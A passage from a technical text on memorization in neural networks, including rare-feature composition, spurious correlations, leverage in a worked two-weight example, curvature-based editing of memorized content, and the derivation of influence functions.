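### Rare points in new combinations

The pair experiment counts a memorized photo as useful only if a test photo closely resembles it, but a memorized point might also help with inputs that share just one part with it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies this possibility, first in a linear model. Each input in that model contains a few features from a large set, and the correct output is the sum of their contributions.

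Common features appear in many training points, so the model can estimate their contributions accurately. Suppose one training point contains several common features and a single rare one. If the model fits this point exactly, it attributes the rest of the label, which is the rare feature's true contribution plus the label noise, to the rare feature. The model can then add up the contributions of rare features that never occurred together in training. If an input combines $t$ features that each appeared once, the expected squared error is roughly $\sigma^2 t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.

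This works only if two rare features seldom occur in the same training point, because a point containing both doesn't determine how to divide the remainder between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore have to assume that feature frequencies fall off quickly, and even faster when the labels are noisy. In their simulations, errors rose when the frequencies fell off slowly.

Another experiment used small neural networks. Each input consisted of three images, usually handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. Ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared in one training input. The test inputs contained two of these characters, which never happened in training. The table gives the test loss with no penalty on large parameters and with a strong penalty, which kept the networks from fitting the training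 set as closely.

| How the network combines the three images | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the outputs | 0.176 | 2.874 |
| Processes each separately, then applies one linear layer | 0.166 | 1.554 |
| Processes each separately, then applies two layers | 0.135 | 0.645 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer on | 22.967 | 23.651 |

The networks that processed each image separately did much better when they memorized the training data. The network that mixed the images failed either way, although without the penalty it fitted its training set almost perfectly (a training loss of 0.0023). So memorizing the rare characters helped only if the network's design let it reuse them. But the test inputs contained the same Omniglot images as the training set, so this experiment shows that a network can recombine memorized images, not that it can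 recognize new drawings of the same characters. The strong penalty may also have damaged more than memorization.

### Memorizing an exception instead of learning the rule

Memorization can also stop a network from learning a rule that would have covered the memorized point. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with photos of cows and camels. In the training set, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but not in new photos, where either animal may stand on either background.

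In the mathematical version, each input has a core feature that depends on the animal, a background feature that is easier to learn, and many random features that differ between examples. The background agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Gradient descent learns the background first, which is enough to fit this majority. The remaining errors are on the exceptions, such as cows on sand.

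If the inputs have no random features, the network can fit the exceptions only by learning to recognize the animal, and it then does well on all new examples. If the inputs do have random features, the network can use them to memorize each exception. The loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes the network to learn anything about the animal. Bayat and colleagues prove that in this second case, as the training set grows, a linear classifier comes to predict new examples from the background alone. The proof requires enough random features to make the examples nearly unrelated in those dimensions, and a background signal strong enough to dominate early learning.

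The same weakness appears in real data sets. Waterbirds is a set of bird photos in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but only 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, average accuracy was 95.6% and accuracy on the worst group was 47.2%. In Waterbirds, a fast approximation that avoids retraining also gave higher self-influence for the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) than for the majority groups.

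Bayat and colleagues then obtained a prediction for each training photo from a network that had not trained on it. During the main training, they gave more weight to the photos whose predictions were wrong. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell to 90.4% and 92.4%. Self-influence also fell and became similar across groups. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, since two other methods that adjust the training for hard or minority examples did slightly better on the worst group of Waterbirds.

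### What decides between help and harm

The two lines of work are compatible. Feldman's bound concerns whether a learner fits its rare points, and in Bayat and colleagues' theorem the good and bad classifiers both fit every training point. The good classifier fits the cow on sand by its shape, which recurs in new cows. The bad one fits it by random details that never recur, so it labels that cow correctly but labels the next cow on sand a camel. In Feldman's terms, the bad classifier's coupling is close to zero.

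The effect of memorization also depends on whether the network could have learned a better rule. In Feldman's argument, nothing in the rest of the data predicts a lone example's label, so memorizing it doesn't replace a better rule. For the cow on sand, the other cows provide the information needed to predict the label, but memorization lets the network fit the photo without using it. The damage depends on the new data. A classifier that relies only on the background would be right on 90% of new photos if they had the same mix as the training set, but on only half if each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

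Even within a single task, the strength of the random details can affect whether memorization does harm. Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit a curve from noisy examples, with irrelevant random inputs added. When the random inputs were weak, the model learned the curve and used them only to fit the leftover noise, so its predictions on new inputs stayed close to the truth. Memorization neither helped nor hurt in this case. When the random inputs were ten times stronger, the model learned the curve only partly. Without any random inputs, it bent its curve to pass through every noisy label and did badly on new inputs.

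Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize the literature for treating rare but valid examples and mislabeled ones as a single category of hard cases. They point out that the case for memorizing both also depends on a low rate of label noise. When many of the lone examples have wrong labels, memorizing them causes errors on similar examples.

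Methods that limit memorization of every training point reduce accuracy mainly for rare groups. The main example is differentially private training, which limits how much any single training point can affect the result. Feldman compares two groups in a ten-class problem, each with 5,000 subpopulations, where one group has 50,000 training points and the other has 10,000. Capping every memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) illustrates this with handwritten threes. A network can recognize ordinary threes from their shared shape but has to memorize oddly drawn ones, which makes them far more sensitive to private training.

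## Isolated and clustered points: their effect on parameters and decision boundary

A memorization score measures how much a network's prediction depends on one training point. Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, offer a geometric explanation of why some points matter so much and others hardly at all. According to the paper, memorizable points are isolated, in sparse regions of the space that represents the training data, and memorizing one typically changes the network's parameters and decision boundary a great deal. Points to generalize upon lie in dense clusters, and adding one more changes the parameters and boundary little. The paper presents this as an observation and illustrates it with a sketch.

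Here a training point counts as isolated if few or no similar training points share its label, and as clustered if many do.

### Two weights and 101 points

A linear model with two weights is small enough to check the claim by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ and the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The model predicts the label +1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training picks the weights that minimize

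$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}(w_1x_{i1} + w_2x_{i2} - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

which is half the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty on large weights, with $k = 0.01$.

The training set has 100 points at (1, 0), 99 labeled +1 and one mislabeled −1, and a single point at (0, 1) labeled +1. The 99 points correspond to tabbies labeled "cat", the mislabeled point to a tabby labeled "dog", and the point at (0, 1) to the hairless cat. The mislabeled point has the same input as the 99 others but a different label, so it is isolated by label but not by input. Below, "the isolated point" means the one at (0, 1).

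No point has a nonzero value in both coordinates, so the two weights do not interact. Each weight equals the sum of the labels along its direction, divided by the number of points there plus $k$:

$$w_1 = \frac{99 - 1}{100 + k} = \frac{98}{100.01} \approx 0.9799, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{1 + k} = \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 0.9901.$$

The same formula gives the weights after the removal of any point. Removing an ordinary point changes $w_1$ to 97/99.01, and removing the mislabeled point changes it to 99/99.01. Removing the isolated point leaves only the penalty to determine $w_2$, which becomes 0.

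| Removed point | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ | Change in weights | Output at that point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered point | 0.9797 | 0.9901 | 0.0002 | 0.980, 0.980 |
| Mislabeled point | 0.9999 | 0.9901 | 0.020 | 0.980, 1.000 |
| Isolated point | 0.9799 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990, 0 |

Removing the isolated point moves the weights almost 5,000 times as far as removing an ordinary clustered one. The isolated point is also the only one that the model memorizes. The model labels it correctly when trained on it, but otherwise outputs exactly 0 there, which gives no label. Its memorization score is therefore 1, or 0.5 if a coin flip settles the tie.

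A point can noticeably shift the parameters without the model memorizing it. Removing the mislabeled point moves the weights about 100 times as far as removing an ordinary neighbor, yet its memorization score is 0 because the model outputs 0.98 for it and never predicts its label, −1.

### Leverage

Statisticians have a measure for the difference between the isolated point and the rest. The leverage of a training point is the amount by which the model's output at that point changes when the point's own label changes by one unit. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a textbook, defines it for regression without a penalty. With the penalty, the formula gains a $k$ on the diagonal of the matrix:

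$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X + kI)^{-1} x_i,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Leverage runs from 0, where a point's own label has no effect on the prediction, to 1, where it decides the prediction entirely. Each of the 100 points at (1, 0) has a leverage of 1/100.01, or about 0.01, and the isolated point has 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The mislabeled point has the same leverage as its neighbors, since the formula contains inputs but no labels.

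Leverage and the residual together give the exact effect of removing a point. If $r_i$ is the residual (the label minus the output), the weights change by

$$w^{(-i)} - w = -\frac{(X^\top X + kI)^{-1}x_i\, r_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

Ding also proves that $r_i/(1-h_i)$ is the point's residual when the model is trained without it. The table gives these quantities for the three cases.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Residual when left out |
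|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered point | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Mislabeled point | −1.980 | 0.010 | −2.000 |
| Isolated point | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The isolated point has the smallest residual of the three and the largest effect on the weights. Its residual is small because training on the point moves the model's prediction almost all the way to the point's label. Dividing the residual by $1 - h_i$, which is about 0.01 here, recovers the full error of 1 that the model would make on this point if trained without it. An influence function omits this division, and a later section works out the consequences on the same data.

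In regression without a penalty, the leverages of all training points add up to the number of weights. Here they add up to 1.99, slightly below 2 because of the penalty. The leverages of the 100 clustered points add up to about 1, and the isolated point alone has a leverage of nearly 1. According to Ding, if $s$ points have the same input, none of them can have a leverage above $1/s$. If a second point with the label +1 were added at (0, 1), each of the two points there would have a leverage of about 0.50, and removing one of them would move $w_2$ by only 0.005.

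In a network with many more parameters than training points, this sum no longer forces points to share, so the penalty matters more. Raising $k$ from 0.01 to 10 lowers the output at the isolated point from 0.99 to 0.09, but at the cluster only from 0.98 to 0.89. Becker and colleagues saw something similar in image networks, where a strong penalty on large parameters stopped them from fitting wrong labels.

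Distance from the cluster is a poor guide to leverage. An extra point at (3, 0) would be farther from the cluster than the isolated point, but its leverage would be only 0.08, because the cluster already determines $w_1$. If the isolated point moved to (0.995, 0.1), very close to the cluster, its leverage would still be 0.50. A point has high leverage when it has a component, even a small one, in a direction that no other point shares.

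### Sharp for one point, flat on average

Without the penalty, the curvature of the average loss, given by its Hessian, is 100/101 ≈ 0.99 in the direction of $w_1$ and 1/101 ≈ 0.01 in the direction of $w_2$. Lowering $w_2$ from 0.99 to 0 raises the average loss by only 0.005, while lowering $w_1$ by the same amount raises it by about 0.49.

Moving $w_2$ to 0 raises the isolated point's own loss from 0.00005 to 0.5, so that loss isn't flat in the direction of $w_2$. Each point's loss has a curvature of exactly 1 along the point's own direction, whether the point is isolated or clustered. The average curvature differs between the two directions only because 100 points lie along one and a single point lies along the other.

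Studies of single examples tend to find that the loss is sharply curved around memorized ones, but an average over the data shows little of this curvature. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that these findings only appear to conflict. The sharp directions differ from one memorized example to the next, so they largely disappear in the average, while directions that many examples use stay sharply curved because their curvature adds up.

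The two-weight model cannot fit the mislabeled point because that point has the same input as its neighbors. Real photos always differ in some detail, such as a scratch. Suppose a third input coordinate represents such a detail and is 1 for the mislabeled point and 0 for all the others. The model then gives this coordinate a weight of −1.98, so its output at the mislabeled point becomes −0.98, which matches the wrong label. The point's leverage rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and removing the point returns the third weight to 0. The model has now memorized the point, whose presence changes the output for the other 99 points at (1, 0) by only 0.0002.

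### Removing flat directions from trained networks

If trained networks work in a similar way, memorized content should lie in directions of low average curvature, and removing these directions should erase it while leaving most other abilities intact. Researchers have tested this with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. It is an average over data points,

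$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the sensitivity at point $i$, and it serves as an approximation to the Hessian. A direction that matters for only one of $n$ points gets a value about $1/n$ as large as one that matters for all of them, as with $w_2$ in the example.

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. They passed about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the inputs and gradients at its weight matrices.
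2. From these records they approximated the Fisher information and split each weight matrix into directions, ranked from steepest to flattest.
3. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the steepest directions that together made up 60% of the curvature and set the rest to zero.

They then tested the model on passages that it had recited word for word before the edit. One set came from its training data, and the other contained historical quotations, which none of the methods had used. The table also includes two alternatives. One removes the smallest components of the weight matrices without regard to curvature, and the other learns what to remove from examples of memorized passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

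| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Learned from memorized examples | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Removing the flat directions almost eliminated recitation but made general prediction somewhat worse. Removing the smallest components worked about as well, so this experiment alone does not show that curvature is the reason. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the rankings by curvature and by size may overlap.

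Their experiment with images is closer to label memorization. They gave random labels to 10% of the ImageNet training photos and trained an image model with 86 million parameters. The model predicted the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labeled photos and the true label for 10.5%. After they removed flat directions from two layers, it predicted the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new photos rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing the smallest components instead reduced predictions of the random label just as much, but the model recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and its accuracy on new photos hardly improved (67.8%).

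The flat directions also contain useful knowledge. The edited language model retained 95–106% of its score on logical reasoning tasks but only 66–74% on mathematics. On one word problem it reproduced the unedited model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost rarely mentioned facts, such as who runs a given company, much more than common ones. Merullo and colleagues think that arithmetic may depend on directions that only a narrow range of inputs use, whether or not the model has memorized particular sums. So flatness indicates that few inputs rely on a direction, and those inputs may include useful rare cases as well as mislabeled examples.

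### Which layers, and whose curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, ran a more controlled version of this test on ResNet-20, a small image network. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set in one experiment, and mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 photos in another. They trained the network until it fitted every training point, computed each layer's Fisher information exactly, and kept only the steepest directions in a layer's weights.

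In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for near-maximum accuracy on ordinary photos, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both groups rose together as directions were added back, and no choice of directions separated the two. The network's internal descriptions of the two groups had converged by that layer.

With wrong labels, the outcome also depended on which data were used to compute the Fisher information. When Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labeled photos, the steepest directions across the whole network favored the true labels, and the network began to ignore the wrong ones. When they included the mislabeled photos, this separation broke down for the network as a whole but remained visible in some individual layers. This limits the method's use for finding wrong labels, because it works best when the correct labels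 are already known.

They also looked at how many training points contribute to each direction. For a direction $u$, the contribution of point $i$ is $c_i = u^\top F_i u$, and the participation ratio is

$$\Psi = \frac{(\sum_i c_i)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The ratio equals 1 if all $n$ points contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one contributes. In the two-weight example, it is 0.99 for the direction of $w_1$ and 0.01 for that of $w_2$. In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the steepest directions to the flattest. Ordinary photos contributed most in the steepest directions and noise images in the flattest, as the theory predicts.

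This pattern was absent in the network with wrong labels, where mislabeled and correctly labeled photos contributed in the same proportion to steep and flat directions. The two-weight example suggests a reason. The Fisher information depends on the input and the network's predictions, not on the given label, and a mislabeled photo of a frog is still an ordinary photo of a frog. In the original two-weight data, too, the mislabeled point has the same leverage as its 99 neighbors. Such a point differs from its neighbors because its label conflicts with theirs, and a measure built only on inputs and predictions can miss that conflict.

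Bernstein and colleagues reproduce the basic effect in a linear model whose inputs have $r$ informative features and $d$ random ones. They call the random features a barcode because these differ from point to point and carry no information about the true label. When some training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcode to fit part of the error. If one deletes the barcode weights after training, the expected squared error on new, correctly labeled data falls by

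$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise and $n$ is the number of training points. With $n - r = 1{,}000$, the factor after $\sigma^2$ is about 0.01 for 10 barcode features and 9 for 900 of them. The formula holds only when the barcode is shorter than the effective number of training points, so it doesn't cover a model that fits every label exactly. In this model, too, deleting flat directions can do harm. When an informative feature varies too little across the data, its direction blends with those of the barcode, and an edit that removes the noise removes part of the signal with it.

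A network can store a rule and its exceptions in separate directions but in the same neurons. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, with many wrong answers in the training set. Each neuron's weights formed wave patterns. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in every neuron, test accuracy was nearly perfect, even after training with 80% wrong labels. The discarded frequencies contained most of the memorized noise. Dividing the network by neurons instead also improved test accuracy, but by less, because the same neurons served both the rule and the exceptions.

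### The decision boundary

In the two-weight model, the decision boundary is the line through the origin where $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = 0$. Removing an ordinary clustered point rotates this line by 0.006 degrees, and removing the mislabeled one rotates it by 0.6 degrees. Removing the isolated point rotates it by 45 degrees, so that it passes through (0, 1).

The rotation changes the predicted label in about a quarter of the plane, but no other training point lies in that region. If new data were distributed like the training data, only about one new point in 101 would be affected. The change is even more local in the version with a third coordinate, where memorizing the wrong label reverses the prediction for inputs that have the extra detail and hardly affects inputs that lack it. The claim by Kounavis and colleagues that isolated points change the boundary significantly is therefore true of the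 boundary's geometry, but such a change can leave the labels of most new inputs the same.

Evidence from networks also suggests that the changes to the decision boundary are local. When Merullo and colleagues removed the flat directions from an image model, its predictions for two-thirds of the photos with random labels went back to the true class, as one would expect if each wrong label had created a small pocket inside the true class's region. This evidence is indirect because the experiment checked predictions at the training photos and did not map the boundary around them.

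Bernstein and colleagues tried to change a network's prediction for one training photo at a time by computing the Fisher information for that photo and removing its steepest directions from the network. The prediction moved away from the given label more often for mislabeled photos than for correctly labeled ones, and for mislabeled photos it switched to the true label more often than it stayed wrong. Predictions for other photos barely changed. After they removed nine directions for a mislabeled photo, average accuracy on new photos fell from 73.4% to 72.4%, and the network still predicted the wrong label for 99.8% of the mislabeled photos as a group.

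The noise images were less independent of one another. Removing nine directions for one noise image barely changed accuracy on ordinary new photos (from 84.3% to 83.4%) but lowered overall accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. The network had evidently stored them partly in shared directions. This agrees with Attri and Guth's finding that networks do not memorize each photo separately, but differs from the two-weight model, where the isolated point has its own direction.

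Editing parameters differs from retraining without a point, because retraining lets all the other parameters adjust. Feldman and Zhang did retrain after removing helpful memorized photos from CIFAR-100, and there too almost all the lost accuracy was on the few test photos that the removed ones had influenced most.

### Isolated in which representation?

The two-weight model classifies its inputs directly, but a network first transforms them through many layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called a representation of the photo, and the last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary in the final representation. A photo can be isolated in one representation and clustered in another.

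Feldman and Zhang ran a relevant experiment while trying to reduce the computation needed for memorization scores. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and saved its final representation of every training photo. They then repeated their subset procedure using 4,000 linear classifiers trained on these representations in place of the full networks, which made training 720 times faster.

| | Full networks | Last layer only |
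|---|---|---|
| Training photos with a memorization score above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Accuracy on new photos | 72.3% | 75.8% |

Almost all of the memorization disappeared. The last layer had enough capacity to memorize, with more than 200,000 parameters for 50,000 photos. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which put each memorized photo close to others with the same label. A linear classifier that never trained on the photo could then label it correctly from these neighbors.

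The same thing happens in the two-weight example if earlier layers move the isolated point from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its leverage falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and removing it moves the weights by 0.0002 instead of 0.990. The model would still label the point correctly after its removal, so its memorization score would be 0, even though the earlier layers may have moved the point only because they had trained on it.

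The 38 photos are therefore not a reliable count of what the network memorized. The saved representation came from a network trained on every photo, so none of the linear classifiers truly left a photo out. Their accuracy is further evidence of this, since they were 3.5 percentage points more accurate on new photos than full networks trained on 70% of the data, and almost exactly as accurate as the network that supplied the representation (75.9%). Training only linear classifiers also gave poor estimates of influence on other photos. It found 457 pairs of training and test photos with high estimated influence, but in most pairs the two photos did not look alike.

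Determining whether a photo is isolated in a network's representation takes a network that was not trained on that photo, which again requires retraining. The choice of representation also matters for methods that use a single trained network. To save computation, Kounavis and colleagues propose calculating influence only from the parameters of the final classifier. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, such a classifier received representations in which nearly all the memorized photos had already become clustered points.

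## How an influence function estimates the effect of one point

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training point from the effect of a tiny change in the point's weight, which calculus gives without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, when a typical problem had a few dozen data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

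### Giving one point slightly more weight

Let $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ be a training point, $L(z_i, \theta)$ its loss, and $R(\theta)$ the average loss over all $n$ points, plus any penalty on large parameters. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize $R$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.

Now give one training point $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that its loss counts $1/n + \epsilon$ instead of $1/n$. The minimum moves to new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, and the gradient of the new objective is zero there:

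$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the distance the parameters have moved. If it is small, the gradient of $R$ at the new parameters is its gradient at the old ones plus the Hessian $H$ times $\Delta$. The old gradient was zero, so only $H\Delta$ remains. The point's own gradient also changes a little along the way, but that change is about as small as $\epsilon$ and has another factor of $\epsilon$ in front of it, so it drops out. This leaves

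$$H\Delta + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0.$$

Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of the point on the parameters:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon = 0} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The negative gradient is the direction in which the loss at $z$ falls fastest. Giving $z$ more weight therefore moves the parameters toward fitting it better, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts the move for the curvature of the average loss.

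Removing the point lowers its weight from $1/n$ to zero, which corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Kounavis and colleagues write out every term that this derivation drops and assume that each is negligible. They don't need to assume this for the higher-order terms in the expansion of the gradient, because for a smooth loss those terms shrink faster than $\epsilon$ and vanish from the derivative. The formula for the derivative is therefore exact. The only approximation is in the last step, which assumes that the parameters keep moving in a straight line at the same rate until the point's weight reaches zero.

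### From parameters to the loss at another point

The loss at another point $z'$ changes because the parameters do. By the chain rule, its derivative is the gradient at $z'$ times the movement of the parameters:

$$\left.\frac{dL(z', \hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon = 0} = -\nabla L(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This is Koh and Liang's sign convention. A negative value means that $z$ helps the model at $z'$, since more weight on $z$ lowers the loss there. Removing $z$ changes the loss at $z'$ by about $-1/n$ times this value, so removing a helpful point raises the loss.

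Other papers reverse the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines its score as minus the derivative, so a positive score marks a training point whose removal would make the model less confident. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) considers adding a point instead of removing it, and applies the formula to any measurable output of the model. If that output is the log-probability of a correct answer, a positive influence means that adding the point would make that answer more likely. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper follows to interpret the sign of its scores.

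For the two-weight model from the previous section, the table checks the estimates for removing a point against the result of retraining without it.

| Effect of the removal | Mislabeled point, estimate | Retrained | Ordinary clustered point, estimate | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in $w_1$ | +0.0198 | +0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Change in loss at another ordinary point | −0.0004 | −0.0002 | +0.000004 | +0.000004 |
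| Change in loss at the removed point | +0.0392 | +0.0398 | +0.000004 | +0.000004 |

The estimates all have the correct sign. Without the mislabeled point, $w_1$ rises toward 1, the ordinary points fit better and the mislabeled point fits worse. The estimated change in $w_1$ is too small by 1%, which is the point's leverage. The estimated effect on an ordinary point's loss is about twice the true one, because the formula extends the loss along its current slope, while the actual loss flattens out as the output approaches the label. The estimate even implies a negative squared error after the removal. The table omits the isolated point because its estimate is wrong by a factor of about 100, which a later section covers.

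### Three quantities called influence

Researchers use the word "influence" for three different numbers.

The first is the size of the parameter change, measured as the length of the vector $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. This gives one number per training point without needing a test point, and the next section applies the threshold $D$ to it. But the number depends on how the model is parameterized. For example, expressing an input in different units rescales the matching weight, which changes this length even if every prediction stays the same.

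An influence function can also estimate a training point's effect on the loss at a chosen test point, which is a form of cross-influence. This effect can be positive or negative, and it varies with the test point. A training point can therefore have a large influence on the parameters and almost none on a given prediction.

The third is self-influence, the effect on the loss at the training point itself. Setting $z' = z$ in the formula and writing $g$ for the point's gradient gives $-g^\top H^{-1} g$. To see its sign, split $g$ into components along the principal directions $u_j$ of the Hessian, whose curvatures are $\lambda_j$:

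$$g^\top H^{-1} g = \sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top g)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term is a square divided by a positive curvature, so the sum can't be negative. To first order, giving a point more weight therefore never raises the loss at that point, and removing the point never lowers it. The sign is the same for the tabby, the hairless cat and the dog labeled "cat", so self-influence can distinguish them only by its size.

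The three numbers can also rank the same points very differently. In the two-weight model, removing the mislabeled point moves the parameters about 100 times as far as removing an ordinary neighbor does, but the mislabeled point's self-influence is nearly 10,000 times the neighbor's, because the gradient appears twice in the self-influence formula.

This kind of self-influence is a change in a single model's loss, unlike the memorization score, so the two can disagree. In the table, the mislabeled point has a much larger self-influence than the other point, but its memorization score is 0.

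### What the inverse Hessian does to a gradient

The inverse Hessian divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. In the two-weight model, where the curvatures are about 0.99 and 0.01, it multiplies a gradient along $w_1$ by about 1 and a gradient along $w_2$ by about 100. Two points with equally large gradients can therefore have very different influences. Moving the parameters in a steep direction would make the model less accurate on many other points, so those points resist the move. In a flat direction, there is almost no resistance. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as a measure of this resistance. The term lets an influence function reflect a point's isolation without comparing the point to its neighbors.

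For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels, a training point's influence on a test point is the product of three factors. The first two are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label at the training point and at the test point. The third is the similarity of the two inputs, weighted by the inverse Hessian.

Koh and Liang tested the effect of these factors on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a positive similarity. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful training points were other 7s. When Koh and Liang instead left out the factor for the error at the training point, they overestimated the influence of many points that the model already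 fitted well.

Dividing by curvature also amplifies noise. Estimating the Hessian of a large model from samples of the data introduces noise, and *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the variance of the result in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ grows with $1/\lambda^2$. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has 10,000 times the variance. As the previous section described, much of the memorized content in language and image models lies in flat directions, so the estimates are least reliable in the directions that matter most for isolated points.

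### Which assumptions a network breaks

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. The Hessian must also be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction, because otherwise the Hessian may have no inverse. The change in the point's weight must have only small effects. The two-weight model meets the first two conditions because of its penalty on large weights.

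The formula is often derived by assuming that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, but neural networks usually meet neither condition. A network with more parameters than training points can fit the data equally well with many different parameters, and its starting point affects which ones it ends up with. Training also tends to stop before the gradient reaches zero, at a point where the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the implicit function theorem, which needs only a local minimum with an invertible Hessian. But even then, the theorem describes the minimum near the trained parameters, and retraining from scratch can lead to a different one.

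The third assumption can fail in any model, even when $n$ is 50,000 and each point has a weight of only $1/n$. Whether it holds depends on how strongly the other points constrain the parameters. In the two-weight model, every point has a weight of 1/101, but the estimate is nearly exact for a clustered point and useless for the isolated one.

Koh and Liang tried the method anyway on a small network with 2,616 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. The network had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite. To be able to invert the Hessian, they added damping, a small constant $\lambda$ on its diagonal. For the 100 training points with the most influence on a test digit, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by removing each point and training the finished network for another 30,000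 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. This keeps the comparison close to the parameters where the formula applies.

### Damping and the proximal Bregman response

Damping replaces $1/\lambda_j$ with $1/(\lambda_j + \lambda)$ for each direction, so no multiplier can exceed $1/\lambda$. In the two-weight model, a damping of 0.01 cuts the multiplier for $w_2$ from 100 to about 50 and leaves the one for $w_1$ almost unchanged. A damping of 1 reduces the multipliers to 0.99 for $w_2$ and 0.50 for $w_1$, which removes most of the contrast between the isolated direction and the crowded one. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, note that as damping grows without limit, the score reduces to plain similarity between gradients.

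Small damping may not be enough if the Hessian has strongly negative curvature. Many researchers therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top H_i J_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how the network's outputs on $x_i$ respond to the parameters and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ never has negative curvature, and $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. For classifiers trained with the usual log loss, $G$ equals the Fisher information from the previous section. The influence on the parameters becomes

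$$-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^s),$$

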